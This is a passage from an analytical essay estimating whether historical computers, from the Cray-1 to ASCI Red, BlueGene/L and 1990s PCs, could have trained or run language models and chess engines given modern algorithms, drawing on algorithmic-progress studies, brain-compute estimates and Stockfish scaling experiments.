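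After these changes, Karpathy started running out of easy improvements, partly because many later inventions only matter in much larger networks. More data still helped. With 50,000 training pictures and 100 passes, the old method made 54 errors. That is 30 times as much training, or about three months on the Sun. Adding the modern techniques to the larger set cut the errors to 24. He concluded that in 1989 he would have been "upper-bounded" without a bigger computer.

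Karpathy's experiment is only an indirect test of whether better learning methods would have made training practical on older computers. He kept the network the same size and counted errors, but the argument depends on how much less computation could have matched the accuracy of 1989, which he didn't measure.

Some of the evidence supports McCarthy. The network does about 64,000 multiplications per picture and as many additions, so the original training took about 64 billion operations. A Cray-1, the best computer of 1976, could do that in eight minutes at the speed of the Los Alamos routines, or in an hour and a quarter at a tenth of that speed. It was therefore fast enough to train a useful digit reader 13 years before LeCun's group did so.

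### How much of the progress needs a large computer

For language models, researchers ask how much less computation a new method needs to match the performance of an old one. They usually call this reduction algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term a bit of a misnomer because better data also contribute.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The figure of 57,500 years for ASCI Red is based on the methods of 2024, so it already includes these gains. Dividing it by 22,000, which would leave less than three years, would count the same improvements twice.

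Still, if methods improved that much in 11 years, perhaps they could improve as much again. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a much faster rate of improvement for reproducing abilities that some model already has. It forecasts a 20-fold gain over the next year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2-fold and 200-fold, a range too wide to settle much. Developers who are catching up can also train on text written by stronger models, which didn't exist in 1997.

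Most of the measured progress helps only people with large computers, which is a more serious problem for old machines. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without various improvements and compared the computation needed to reach the same prediction error. Most improvements reduced it by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped, so all the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

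The exception was the switch from the LSTM, the leading design for language before 2017, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Suppose the part of the error that training can remove falls as C^−α with the LSTM and C^−β with the transformer, where C is training compute and β is larger than α. The transformer then reduces the compute needed to match an LSTM trained with compute C by a factor proportional to C^(1−α/β), which grows with C.

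Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes figures from an earlier version of the paper. The transformer needs about 6 times less computation than the LSTM in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 28 times less in one of 10^17. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore roughly doubles the transformer's advantage.

The same trend would make the transformer look unimpressive in small experiments. A Cray-1 does about 1.2 × 10^13 operations in a day. Extrapolating the trend down to that much compute gives a saving of about a factor of 1.4, which researchers could easily have missed or put down to luck. The trend may not hold at such a small scale, but someone who thought of the transformer in 1977 might well have tried it for a day and dropped it.

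Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from 2012 to 2023 was about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations, but perhaps only 20-fold for one of 10^16. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a follow-up by one of those researchers, puts the gain at 10^18 operations at about 155-fold. In a year, a Cray-1 can do about 4 × 10^15 operations, ASCI Red 4 × 10^19 and BlueGene/L 9 × 10^21. So another 11 years of similar progress would give BlueGene/L most of the full benefit, but would help a Cray-1 by a factor of less than 20, far short of the 550 million it needs.

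The estimates for small runs are more reliable because the experiments used models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The figure of 3,360 is an extrapolation, and a small error in the exponents would change it a lot. The experiments left out better data and some newer designs. When Gundlach and colleagues added other researchers' estimates for these, the total for small runs was still below 100.

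*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their finding and gives an extreme model of it, in which ability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms don't raise ability until training compute increases. If this model were accurate, better methods could never have made up for a slow computer.

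But the paper also suggests an explanation more favourable to the rescue. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they had large computers. People who had only a Cray-1 for 40 years might have found quite different methods, better suited to it.

There is some evidence for this. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters) to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. From May 2024 to March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that nearly all of this 31-fold gain came from doing fewer operations, and that the gains were, if anything, slightly larger for smaller models. The contest's founder thinks some of the tricks wouldn't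 work on large models.

So people who compete at a small size do find methods that suit it. dbrll's work on the PDP-11, which cut training from six and a half hours to five and a half minutes, also suggests this, although part of that gain came from writing faster code. But the contest's model is small only by modern standards. If the starting program used 10 billion tokens, as Karpathy's own copy of the smallest GPT-2 roughly did, the record run still takes about 2.6 × 10^17 operations. A Cray-1 would need about 60 years for that, down from 1,700 for the starting program, and couldn't fit the model in memory.

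### Training a GPT-2 today

Karpathy's nanochat is a short program for training a small chatbot. It has a public contest for the shortest training time needed to beat the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2's average score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives an operation count only for the record of January 2026, which took 4.33 × 10^19 operations, or about 1/23 of what OpenAI probably used. The March record used a model of the same depth but 8.7 tokens per parameter instead of 12. If the number of operations fell in proportion, it was about 3.1 × 10^19. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* lists a later record of 1.65 hours, down from 1.80 in March, but no operation count.

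| Training run | Operations | Cray-1 | ASCI Red | BlueGene/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 level, January 2026 | 4.3 × 10^19 | 9,800 years | 375 days | 43 hours |
| GPT-2 level, March 2026 | about 3.1 × 10^19 | 7,100 years | 9 months | 31 hours |
| Smallest GPT-2, speedrun record | about 2.6 × 10^17 | 60 years | 2.3 days | 16 minutes |

These times use the same speeds as the earlier estimates of 24 years on ASCI Red and 41 days on BlueGene/L, so they also leave out memory limits and the inefficiency of a real program. Even if the job took twice as long, ASCI Red could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 in about a year and a half. The largest computer of 1997 was therefore fast enough to train GPT-2 with the methods of 2026. This is real support for the argument that better learning methods would have made training feasible, although GPT-2 is far below human level.

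Operation counts are a better guide here than hours or dollars. Between January and March the record time fell by 41%, but the number of operations fell by only about 28%. Part of the difference comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than 16-bit arithmetic on an H100 but wouldn't have sped up ASCI Red.

The fall in price overstates the progress in methods even more. Karpathy's January run in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* cost $73, about 600 times less than OpenAI's $43,000. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that this reduction combines 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data would have helped the owner of an old computer. Together they come to 40×, reasonably close to the 23× to 32× from the operation counts, and the difference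 is smaller than the uncertainty in GPT-2's original operation count.

Part of the benefit of better data would not have been available in 1997. The January run used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages that Hugging Face selected with the help of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Switching to Nvidia's ClimbMix then cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. A laboratory with ASCI Red would have had no large model to help select pages, so it would have had to pay people to read and select them.

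How much this matters depends on why the newer data work better. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) thinks that a large share of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he relies on experience and gives little detailed evidence. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* puts the effect of data quality at only two- to fourfold since GPT-2 and attributes more to how developers use the data. OpenAI went through its text about ten times, while newer training runs mostly use fresh text once. Someone in 1997 who knew this could have saved the computation without help from a larger model, as long as they had enough text.

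AI agents found all the improvements in the March record by themselves, in experiments on a model half as deep. Training a model of that depth takes about five minutes on eight H100s, or roughly 10^18 operations. Each experiment would take more than a week on ASCI Red and over 200 years on a Cray-1.

### Learning as cheaply as a person

People learn with relatively little computation, which is the best reason to think that much more efficient training methods exist. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as one year of that engineer's work. For AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky put the same ratio at "several hundred million", which Byrnes thinks he got by extrapolating from language models.

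The models trained so far fall in between. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computation as generating 45 trillion, which would take about 140,000 years at ten tokens a second. That is 7,000 times the ratio for a person, but much less than Karnofsky's figure implies.

Converting the human ratio into a training time on an old machine requires an estimate of how much computation a brain does. Byrnes starts from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. Carlsmith allowed between 1 and 100 operations per signal, but Byrnes thinks one is enough, because much of what a synapse contributes seems no more complicated than a simple logical step. This gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

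At 1.3 trillion operations a second, ASCI Red would run a learner like this about 77 times too slowly, so 20 years of growing up would take over 1,500 years. A Cray-1 would be about 600,000 times too slow even at its peak speed and would take about 12 million years. BlueGene/L would be nearly three times faster than necessary and could finish in about seven years.

Byrnes considers 10^14 a very conservative upper limit because a program could use the brain's method of learning without imitating every neuron, just as a laptop can multiply two numbers without simulating each transistor in a pocket calculator. His other example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A program that imitated the console perfectly had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, but programs that imitated it just well enough to play the games ran on 25-megahertz PCs in the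 1990s.

He suggests that this might cut the training compute by a factor of 100, but doesn't justify the number. If he's right, ASCI Red could train its engineer in 15 years, which is slow but no longer absurd, and BlueGene/L could do it in less than a month. The Cray-1 would still need over 100,000 years, and its 8 MB of memory is less than a thousandth of the 10 GB that Byrnes originally allowed for what a person knows.

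### Doubts about the comparison

Unlike a language model, which starts out random, a newborn's brain has a structure that evolution developed over hundreds of millions of years. Some people regard this as training not counted in the 20 years. Byrnes agrees that evolution tuned the brain to some extent, mainly in its layout and in settings such as how fast each part learns. But he doubts that evolution did more than a small team of programmers could reproduce by trial and error.

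The size of the human genome limits what evolution can pass on. Three billion letters at two bits each come to 750 MB, and only part of that concerns the brain. This is far too much for a Cray-1 but would fit easily on ASCI Red. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the AI researcher Carl Shulman cited research that describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. He said people differ from chimpanzees largely in having a brain three times as big and a longer childhood in which to learn. That makes it less likely that human intelligence depends on much complex new machinery, but it leaves open how much machinery all primates share.

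Nobody would have to repeat evolution to use its results. If the 1997 laboratory had a tape with the design of a newborn brain, it could skip the whole search and would only need the compute for the 20 years of training. The amount of compute evolution used therefore matters much more for how hard such a design is to discover than for how hard it is to train.

Another of Shulman's arguments would explain people's low ratio without assuming that the brain has a better learning method. Learning for longer is dangerous for an animal. If it has an even chance of dying every three months, only about one in 1,000 survives a childhood of 30 months, so evolution favours short childhoods even when a longer one would make the animal much cleverer. A company that trains a model for ten times as long pays only about ten times as much. Shulman said that, by the rule DeepMind published in 2022, a brain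 of human size should ideally have "many millions of years of education".

One can roughly reproduce that figure. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses counts as one parameter, training at 20 tokens per parameter would take 2 × 10^15 tokens. A person taking in ten tokens per second would need about six million years to receive them all.

Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it is most of the explanation. He thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than the number of synapses suggests. If it holds 10 GB at 2 bits per parameter, it is equivalent to a 40-billion-parameter model, and the ideal education under DeepMind's rule would last about 2,500 years. People also tend to stop improving at many skills, which would be odd if they were nowhere near the end of their training. DeepMind's rule describes transformers, so it may not apply to brains.

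Shulman's argument also explains only the ratio, not the total. By Byrnes's upper limit, 20 years of learning, enough to produce a competent engineer, take about 6 × 10^22 operations. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes nearly 40 times as many. Shulman himself thinks brains are more efficient than current models and that algorithms have room to catch up.

Jacob Cannell objects that training a human-level AI would take, by his estimate, about 1,000 graphics chips rather than one, because of the memory it needs. At 24 GB per chip, that is 24 TB, about 40 times as much as ASCI Red had but within BlueGene/L's 32 TB. Byrnes replies that the brain stores many things repeatedly. For example, hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex probably each have to learn to detect edges, whereas a program can learn this once and use it everywhere.

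Byrnes himself later guessed that a model needs much more memory during training than afterwards. So it seems Cannell could be right about training a model even if Byrnes is right about running one. If Cannell is right about training, ASCI Red had too little memory for it, however fast the learning method.

The most basic difficulty is that nobody has such a method. The brain proves that neurons can learn with this little computation, which is good evidence that current methods are far from the best possible. It doesn't prove that a program for an ordinary computer can do the same. Byrnes's own main worry is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation, and will make up for it with brute force. Until somebody finds the method, one can say only that BlueGene/L might have been fast enough to train a human-level AI.

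Byrnes has since become more definite about what he expects. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he revisits the scenario of a small team building a superintelligence with very little computation, a "brain in a box in a basement". In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he argues that people usually get close to the limit of an approach quite quickly. He thinks that, apart from the transformer itself, learning algorithms for language models have improved less than tenfold since 2018. He expects the big reduction in compute to come from a different kind of AI, which would need "very little compute to get from random initialization to AGI".

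He admits that he has never trained a language model and that the history of language models is not very strong evidence about other kinds of AI. He also doesn't say how much "very little" is. If it means a year on one good gaming PC of 2023, which can do about 8 × 10^13 operations a second, the same training would take between three and four months on BlueGene/L, about 60 years on ASCI Red and about 600,000 years on a Cray-1.

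## Chess engines and reasoning models: ability bought while the program runs

The rescue argument depends on a finished program needing little computation to run. Most of the running times given so far are for a single token or a short answer, but some programs get much of their ability by computing for a long time on each problem. A chess program looks many moves ahead, and a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens of working before it answers. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute. A machine may have enough memory for such a program but be too slow to get much ability out of it.

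Chess is the easiest ability to measure because players have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player with a 200-point lead can expect 0.76 points per game. Garry Kasparov, the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,850.

### Stockfish on old computers

IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 chess chips, beat Kasparov in May 1997. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the blogger hippke asked how a better program would have played on the ordinary computers of the time.

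hippke tested Stockfish 8, a free chess program from 2016. Instead of using old computers, hippke limited the number of positions that the program could examine in a game. The program played 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs, which gave a rating for each limit. hippke then worked out which processor would be just fast enough to examine that many positions, using processor speeds in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

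At 2019 speeds, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At the speed of a 300 MHz Pentium II, a common PC processor in 1997, its rating was still about 3,000. The rating fell to Kasparov's level at 68 MIPS, and a 100 MHz 486 from 1994 runs at about 70 MIPS. By this estimate, a home PC running Stockfish 8 could have played as well as the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

The experiment overstated the old machines' chess strength in two ways. Stockfish stores positions it has already analysed, and hippke gave it 1 GB of memory for this, over a hundred times what a typical home PC had in 1994. MIPS ratings also overstate how fast old processors analyse positions, since a 150 MHz Pentium examines about 20 positions a second for each MIPS, compared with about 47 for a modern desktop chip. hippke expected both effects to be small.

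In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke repeated the test using Stockfish speeds measured on real PCs. hippke started from Stockfish 8's published rating of 3,302, which it earned while examining about 17.5 million positions per move, then repeatedly halved the thinking time and played each version against the next slower one. The last column of the table shows the speed a computer needs with three minutes per move, the average in the Deep Blue match.

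| Positions per move | Rating | Positions per second needed |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | 97,000 |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 6,100 |
| 273,000 | 3,030 | 1,500 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 760 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 380 |
| 17,000 | 2,439 | 95 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 24 |

The first halving lowered the rating by only 14 points and the last one by 335. A somewhat slower computer therefore plays almost as well, but a very slow one plays much worse.

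From these results, hippke moved the date at which a home PC could match Kasparov from 1994 to 1997. But the post's own measurements suggest an earlier date. Interpolating in its table, I estimate that Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 positions per move for a rating of 2,850, or 460 a second at three minutes per move. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines 6,200 a second, and a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 about 1,000. The 1997 date roughly fits a PC with one second per move, so hippke may have treated positions per move as positions per second.

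With three minutes per move, even the 386 would be fast enough to play chess at world championship level, provided that it had enough memory and that ratings from games between programs also hold for games against people. Neither condition is certain, but a home PC of the mid-1990s was very probably fast enough.

The PDP-10 in McCarthy's laboratory was not adequate. It executed about a tenth as many instructions per second as the 386, so it might have examined 100 positions a second. At that speed its rating would be about 2,450, the level of a strong master. If it examined only 20 a second, as the Pentium's MIPS figure implies, its rating would be around 1,800, the level of a good club player. Mac Hack, a well-known program that ran on PDP-10s, played at about 1,500.

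hippke also tried Leela Chess Zero, which judges positions with a large neural network, and found that it scales down "considerably worse". The one comparison in the 2020 post is fairly mild, though. Leela reaches about 3,000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, and Stockfish 8 needs about half as much computation for the same rating. Memory is a more serious obstacle, because some of Leela's networks are too large for an old PC to run at all.

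In 2020 Stockfish adopted a neural network designed for ordinary processors. A move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update the first layer instead of recalculating all of it. The first version had about 10 million parameters and took up about 20 MB, which was too much for most PCs of 1994 but not for a good one of 1998. The Stockfish team described version 18, released in 2026, as stronger than any human even on "older or low-end hardware", but did not name a machine.

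### What it took to make Stockfish

People wrote the rules Stockfish 8 uses to judge a position, but they relied on an enormous number of test games to find out which rules worked. Since 2013, volunteers have lent their computers to Fishtest, a system that plays each proposed version of the program against the current one. The developers accept a change only if the results are statistically convincing. In the release notes for version 8, the Stockfish team told supporters it didn't accept money and would rather have their processor time.

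Convincing results take many games because most improvements are tiny. A change worth two rating points raises the expected score by 0.29 percentage points. If half the games are draws, a single game's result has a standard deviation of 0.35 points. The developers would need about 60,000 games for the gain to be twice the standard error.

By November 2026, Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games, using over 20,900 years of processor time. Only about 1,200 of those years had been used by mid-2018, so most came after Stockfish 8. If a volunteer's processor core examined a million positions a second, those 1,200 years of work would take a 75 MHz Pentium about 190,000 years. A 500 MHz Pentium III from 1999 examines 127,000 positions a second and would need about 9,400 years, so 10,000 volunteers with such PCs could have done the same work in a year. SETI@home, which used volunteers'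 PCs to look for radio signals from other civilisations, started in 1999 and soon had far more than 10,000 users.

Much of this testing was not needed to reach Kasparov's level. Ordinary PC programs got there by about 2006 on the PCs of the time, and Stockfish gained 120 points in Fishtest's first 12 months. But the testing seems to have helped on slow machines. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, the program needed about 370,000 positions per move for a rating of 2,850, if its full-speed rating was 3,200, as hippke assumed. That is more than four times as many as Stockfish 8 needed. The gain on slow machines was probably a by-product, because even the fast games in which developers test changes allow a few million positions per move, and hippke thought that nobody optimises a program for fewer.

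Recent versions of Stockfish also depend on a much larger program. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021), Stockfish began using a network trained on Leela's data in June of that year. Version 19, which the Stockfish team released in September 2026, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong Leela network, which is a form of distillation.

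At a plausible 10 billion operations per position, a large Leela network would need 2 × 10^21 operations to score 200 billion positions. That is about twice what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and it would take ASCI Red 47 years. Leela also had to be trained on a huge number of games against itself before its scores could be used to train another network.

### Computation and understanding

McCarthy reviewed a book on computer chess a few weeks after Deep Blue's victory. In the review, *AI as Sport* (1997), he complained that Deep Blue's level of play required many millions of times as much computing as a human player uses. He thought champion-level play was possible with "enormously less computation".

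Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in the three minutes it had for an average move, according to Simon and Munakata's *AI Lessons* (1997). Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 to match Kasparov, over 200,000 times fewer. The two programs count positions somewhat differently, but that hardly matters with a factor this large. As late as 2007, McCarthy wrote that beating a world champion by brute force and known reliable heuristics required 200 million positions a second, but Stockfish 8 needs fewer than 500.

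The review describes three things that human players do and the programs of the time mostly didn't:

- They consider only the more promising moves.
- They reject a move if a similar one failed in a similar position, unless something relevant has changed.
- They divide the board into parts, analyse each somewhat separately and then consider how the parts interact.

Stockfish does much of the first, dropping most moves or examining them only briefly. It does something loosely like the second, because it keeps track of which moves have worked elsewhere in its search. It doesn't do the third. So McCarthy was also partly right about where the savings would come from. But the programmers found these savings through testing rather than by working out how people think. They started with an idea of why a pruning rule might help, then used thousands of test games to find out whether it did and to tune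 its numerical settings.

He was less successful with Go, for which he considered dividing the board "absolutely necessary". DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016, although nobody had programmed it to divide the board. Its networks may have learned to do something similar from their training games.

McCarthy also proposed a tournament to reward understanding, in which each program would get one second per move on an identical personal computer. Under those rules, Stockfish 8 would have had a rating of about 2,960 on the 500 MHz Pentium III, which came out two years later. It would have won easily because of the 1,200 years of processor time, or somewhat less, used to develop it.

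### Trading training for running time

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training and test-time compute can replace each other. Jones used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained the programs with the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a neural network suggests moves, a search explores what could follow from them, and the network learns from games it plays against itself using the search.

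Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes and saved copies at different stages of training. For the 9-by-9 board, he then let copies search between 1 and 512 positions per move. A poorly trained network with a large search could play as well as a better-trained one with a small search. With every tenfold increase in training, the program needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation per move to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position.

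Ten times as much training compute, C, cuts the running compute needed per move for a given strength, R, by a factor of 15. Since the base-10 logarithm of 15 is 1.18, R is proportional to C^−1.18. For m moves, the total compute, C + mR, is lowest when C = 1.18mR, which means training uses slightly more compute than all the moves together. A company with millions of users should therefore train its model for a long time, while a laboratory that wants only a few answers should train less and wait longer for each.

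The result surprised Jones, who had expected an improvement in play to take much less compute at test time than in training. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network for every position it might meet.

Language models seem to follow a similar rule. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied several techniques for trading training compute against running compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* summarises their finding that each technique can reduce one by about a factor of ten in exchange for increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times as much running compute often improves a model as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute.

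Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the best models at several levels of training compute. On GPQA Diamond, an exam of PhD-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations scored 70% using 111,300 tokens. Models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million tokens, or 14 times as many. (He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but that doesn't match his token counts.)

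This is very close to Jones's result. The match may be partly luck, because the models come from different developers and the comparison counts tokens rather than operations. Models with less training tend to be smaller, so each of their tokens takes less computation and the trade may be better than 14 to 1.

The trade could help the 1977 laboratory, whose computer generated ten tokens a second but needed 9,500 years to train the model. At Jones's rate, the staff could reduce training by a factor of 100, to 95 years, if they accepted answers that took 225 times as long. A 100-word answer would then take about 50 minutes instead of 13 seconds. If they reduced training by another factor of 100, to a year, the answer would take eight days.

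Nobody has shown that the trade works over so wide a range. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts the usual limit at a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training do better at any number of tokens. Extra tokens may also help small models least on harder tasks, where they need the most help. He compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. The smaller one gained more on an easier test, tau2-bench.

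Using more running compute in place of training compute works much better when a computer can check the answers. A model can then make thousands of attempts at a problem and keep one that passes. Brown (2025) found that this let a Llama model with 8 billion parameters outperform single attempts by GPT-4o, a far stronger model, on every task he studied. The share of problems that the model solved at least once often kept rising as the number of attempts grew 10,000-fold. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that up to a million times as much running compute could be useful for tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a program that has to pass automatic tests.

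Repeated attempts also suit an old computer with a slow disk, because one reading of the weights can serve many attempts at once.

### One task on ASCI Red and on a Pentium II

Chatbots once answered most questions in a few hundred tokens, but agents use many more. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports that coding agents use about 1,000 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Most of these are input, such as files and test results the agent has to read. Token use can differ by a factor of 30 between two runs of the same task. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, averaged over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5.

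Other tasks are much shorter. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value, not price* (2026) assumes that a representative agent task takes 60,000 input tokens and 12,000 output tokens.

An old machine can read input faster than it can write output, because it can process many input tokens together. With a 27-billion-parameter model, ASCI Red could read up to 24 tokens a second but write only an estimated four. A 350 MHz Pentium II would have to keep the model on disk. At 4 bits per weight the model takes up 13.5 GB, so loading it from disk at 5 MB a second would take 45 minutes for each output token. Reading input would take about eight minutes per token if good code reached a third of the processor's peak speed.

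| Job | Tokens read | Tokens written | ASCI Red | Pentium II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 100-word answer to a short question | few | 130 | half a minute | 4 days |
| PitchBook's agent task | 60,000 | 12,000 | 1.5 hours | nearly 2 years |
| Average task for Qwen3.8 27B in Artificial Analysis's tests | not counted | 110,000 | 8 hours | 9 years |
| A long coding task | 1.5 million | not counted | 17 hours | 22 years |

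The times for the long coding task may be too high, because an agent often resends its whole history to the model at every step. The count therefore includes the same text many times, but a well-written program would process it only once.

Other estimated times are too low because they leave out the model's record of earlier tokens. A typical model with 27 billion parameters might have 64 layers, each storing 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the record takes 262 KB per token, or 29 GB for 110,000 tokens. ASCI Red can hold this in memory, but the Pentium II would have to keep it on disk and reread it for every new token, which would roughly double the nine years. Some newer model designs need several times less memory for this record.

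So the largest computer of 1997 could have run a reasoning model, taking about a working day per task. That is slow but usable, though expensive. A home PC could not have run one at a bearable speed. It could have run a model with 200 million parameters, which would have written 110,000 tokens in four or five days, but no known model of that size can do these tasks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests that there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent, however its developers distil it.

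The same PC can play superb chess because each step of a chess search takes so little computation. The 500 MHz Pentium III uses about 4,000 clock cycles on each position, while a 27-billion-parameter model needs 54 billion operations for each token.

Reasoning may become shorter. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold because each of the newer model's tokens was more expensive. If its tokens are more expensive because the model is larger, an old computer would gain much less than the token counts suggest.

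The first program to reach a new level of ability may be especially unsuited to an old machine. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that if ability depends on inference compute, the best system could use many orders of magnitude more of it than weaker ones. The 1977 laboratory might receive a tape of a program that its computer can hold but can't make good use of, and have to wait for a version that needs less compute.

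### What remains without long reasoning

The owner of a slow computer could instead tell the model to answer at once. The model would still have many of its abilities. In 2023, before there were reasoning models, GPT-4 could hold a conversation, translate, summarise a document and write short programs. It also scored about 86% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, so a model can retrieve and apply a lot of knowledge without thinking for long.

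A shortage of running compute hurts performance most on problems with many dependent steps. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high school students, OpenAI's o1 went from about 20% to about 80% as its running compute rose an estimated hundredfold (OpenAI's chart has no numbers on the compute axis). Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate that, on AIME-style problems and two other tests, a model without reasoning needs ten times as much training compute to match one with it. The extra training may be worthwhile if a sender with plenty of compute supplies the trained model on tape and the recipient has only a slow computer to run it on.

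Long agent tasks are harder to shorten because an agent must run a test before it can react to the result. According to Epoch AI, the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models helps largely by letting them use longer outputs well, and doesn't seem to increase the number of steps they perform per token. Models are still getting better at reasoning within a single token, apparently at an exponential rate, though this may require larger models.

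In chess, a program can play very well without search. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games, using Stockfish's evaluations of the possible moves. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, where ratings tend to be higher than in tournaments. Stockfish had already done the searching when it produced the training data.

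But this program is a poor choice for an old computer. Even at 4 bits per weight it takes up 135 MB, slightly more than the memory of a good 1998 PC. It scores each legal move separately, so a turn with about 30 legal moves, at 80 tokens each, takes 1.3 trillion operations. A Pentium II would need about three hours per turn, even if it had enough memory and ran at a third of its peak speed. Stockfish 8 would need about a second on the same machine to find a move at Kasparov's level.

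## Whether the cost of finding a program counts as a hardware requirement

In 1975 Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a version of the programming language BASIC for the Altair 8800, an early home computer, without having an Altair. They worked on a larger computer, a PDP-10 at Harvard, using a program Allen had written to imitate the Altair's processor. The Altair was still powerful enough for BASIC, because a computer only has to run the finished program, which people can write on a larger computer or by hand.

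Premise 2 of the rescue argument says that a machine is adequate for AI if a suitable program would run on it. The natural defence is that the computation needed to find a program is not part of the hardware needed to run it. On this view, the 200,000 years a Cray-1 would need to train GPT-2 count only against training, which is one way of producing a program.

Gates and Allen wrote BASIC for the Altair on a larger computer, a PDP-10, but nobody in 1977 had a computer big enough to train GPT-2. To produce an AI program for that year's machines, programmers would have had to understand intelligence well enough to write the program themselves.

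### Programs written from insight

McCarthy expected people to write such a program once they understood intelligence, and Yudkowsky blamed the field's heavy use of computation on researchers' cognitive limitations. If they are right, training is a substitute for understanding, as it clearly is for some tasks. For example, dbrll trained a model to reverse eight digits, but a programmer can spend a couple of minutes writing a loop that does the same thing. The loop is smaller and faster than the model, and always right.

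Programmers can do this because they can state the rule. Broad abilities are harder, and attempts to program them by hand have gone badly.

ELIZA, the psychiatrist program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, can be written in about 200 lines of BASIC. It looks for key words in what the user types, picks the highest-ranked one and gives a stock reply. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a question about the user's father. If it finds no key word, it may return to an earlier remark that contained "my". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private, but the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to test it.

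MYCIN was a 1974 program that diagnosed blood infections. According to McCarthy, it did better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as its users respected its limits. It had concepts for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, hospitals, death or events happening in time. The experts who supplied its rules understood these missing concepts, but the programmers forced what the experts said into a framework that could not represent them. McCarthy concluded that such systems are useful only if their users have common sense.

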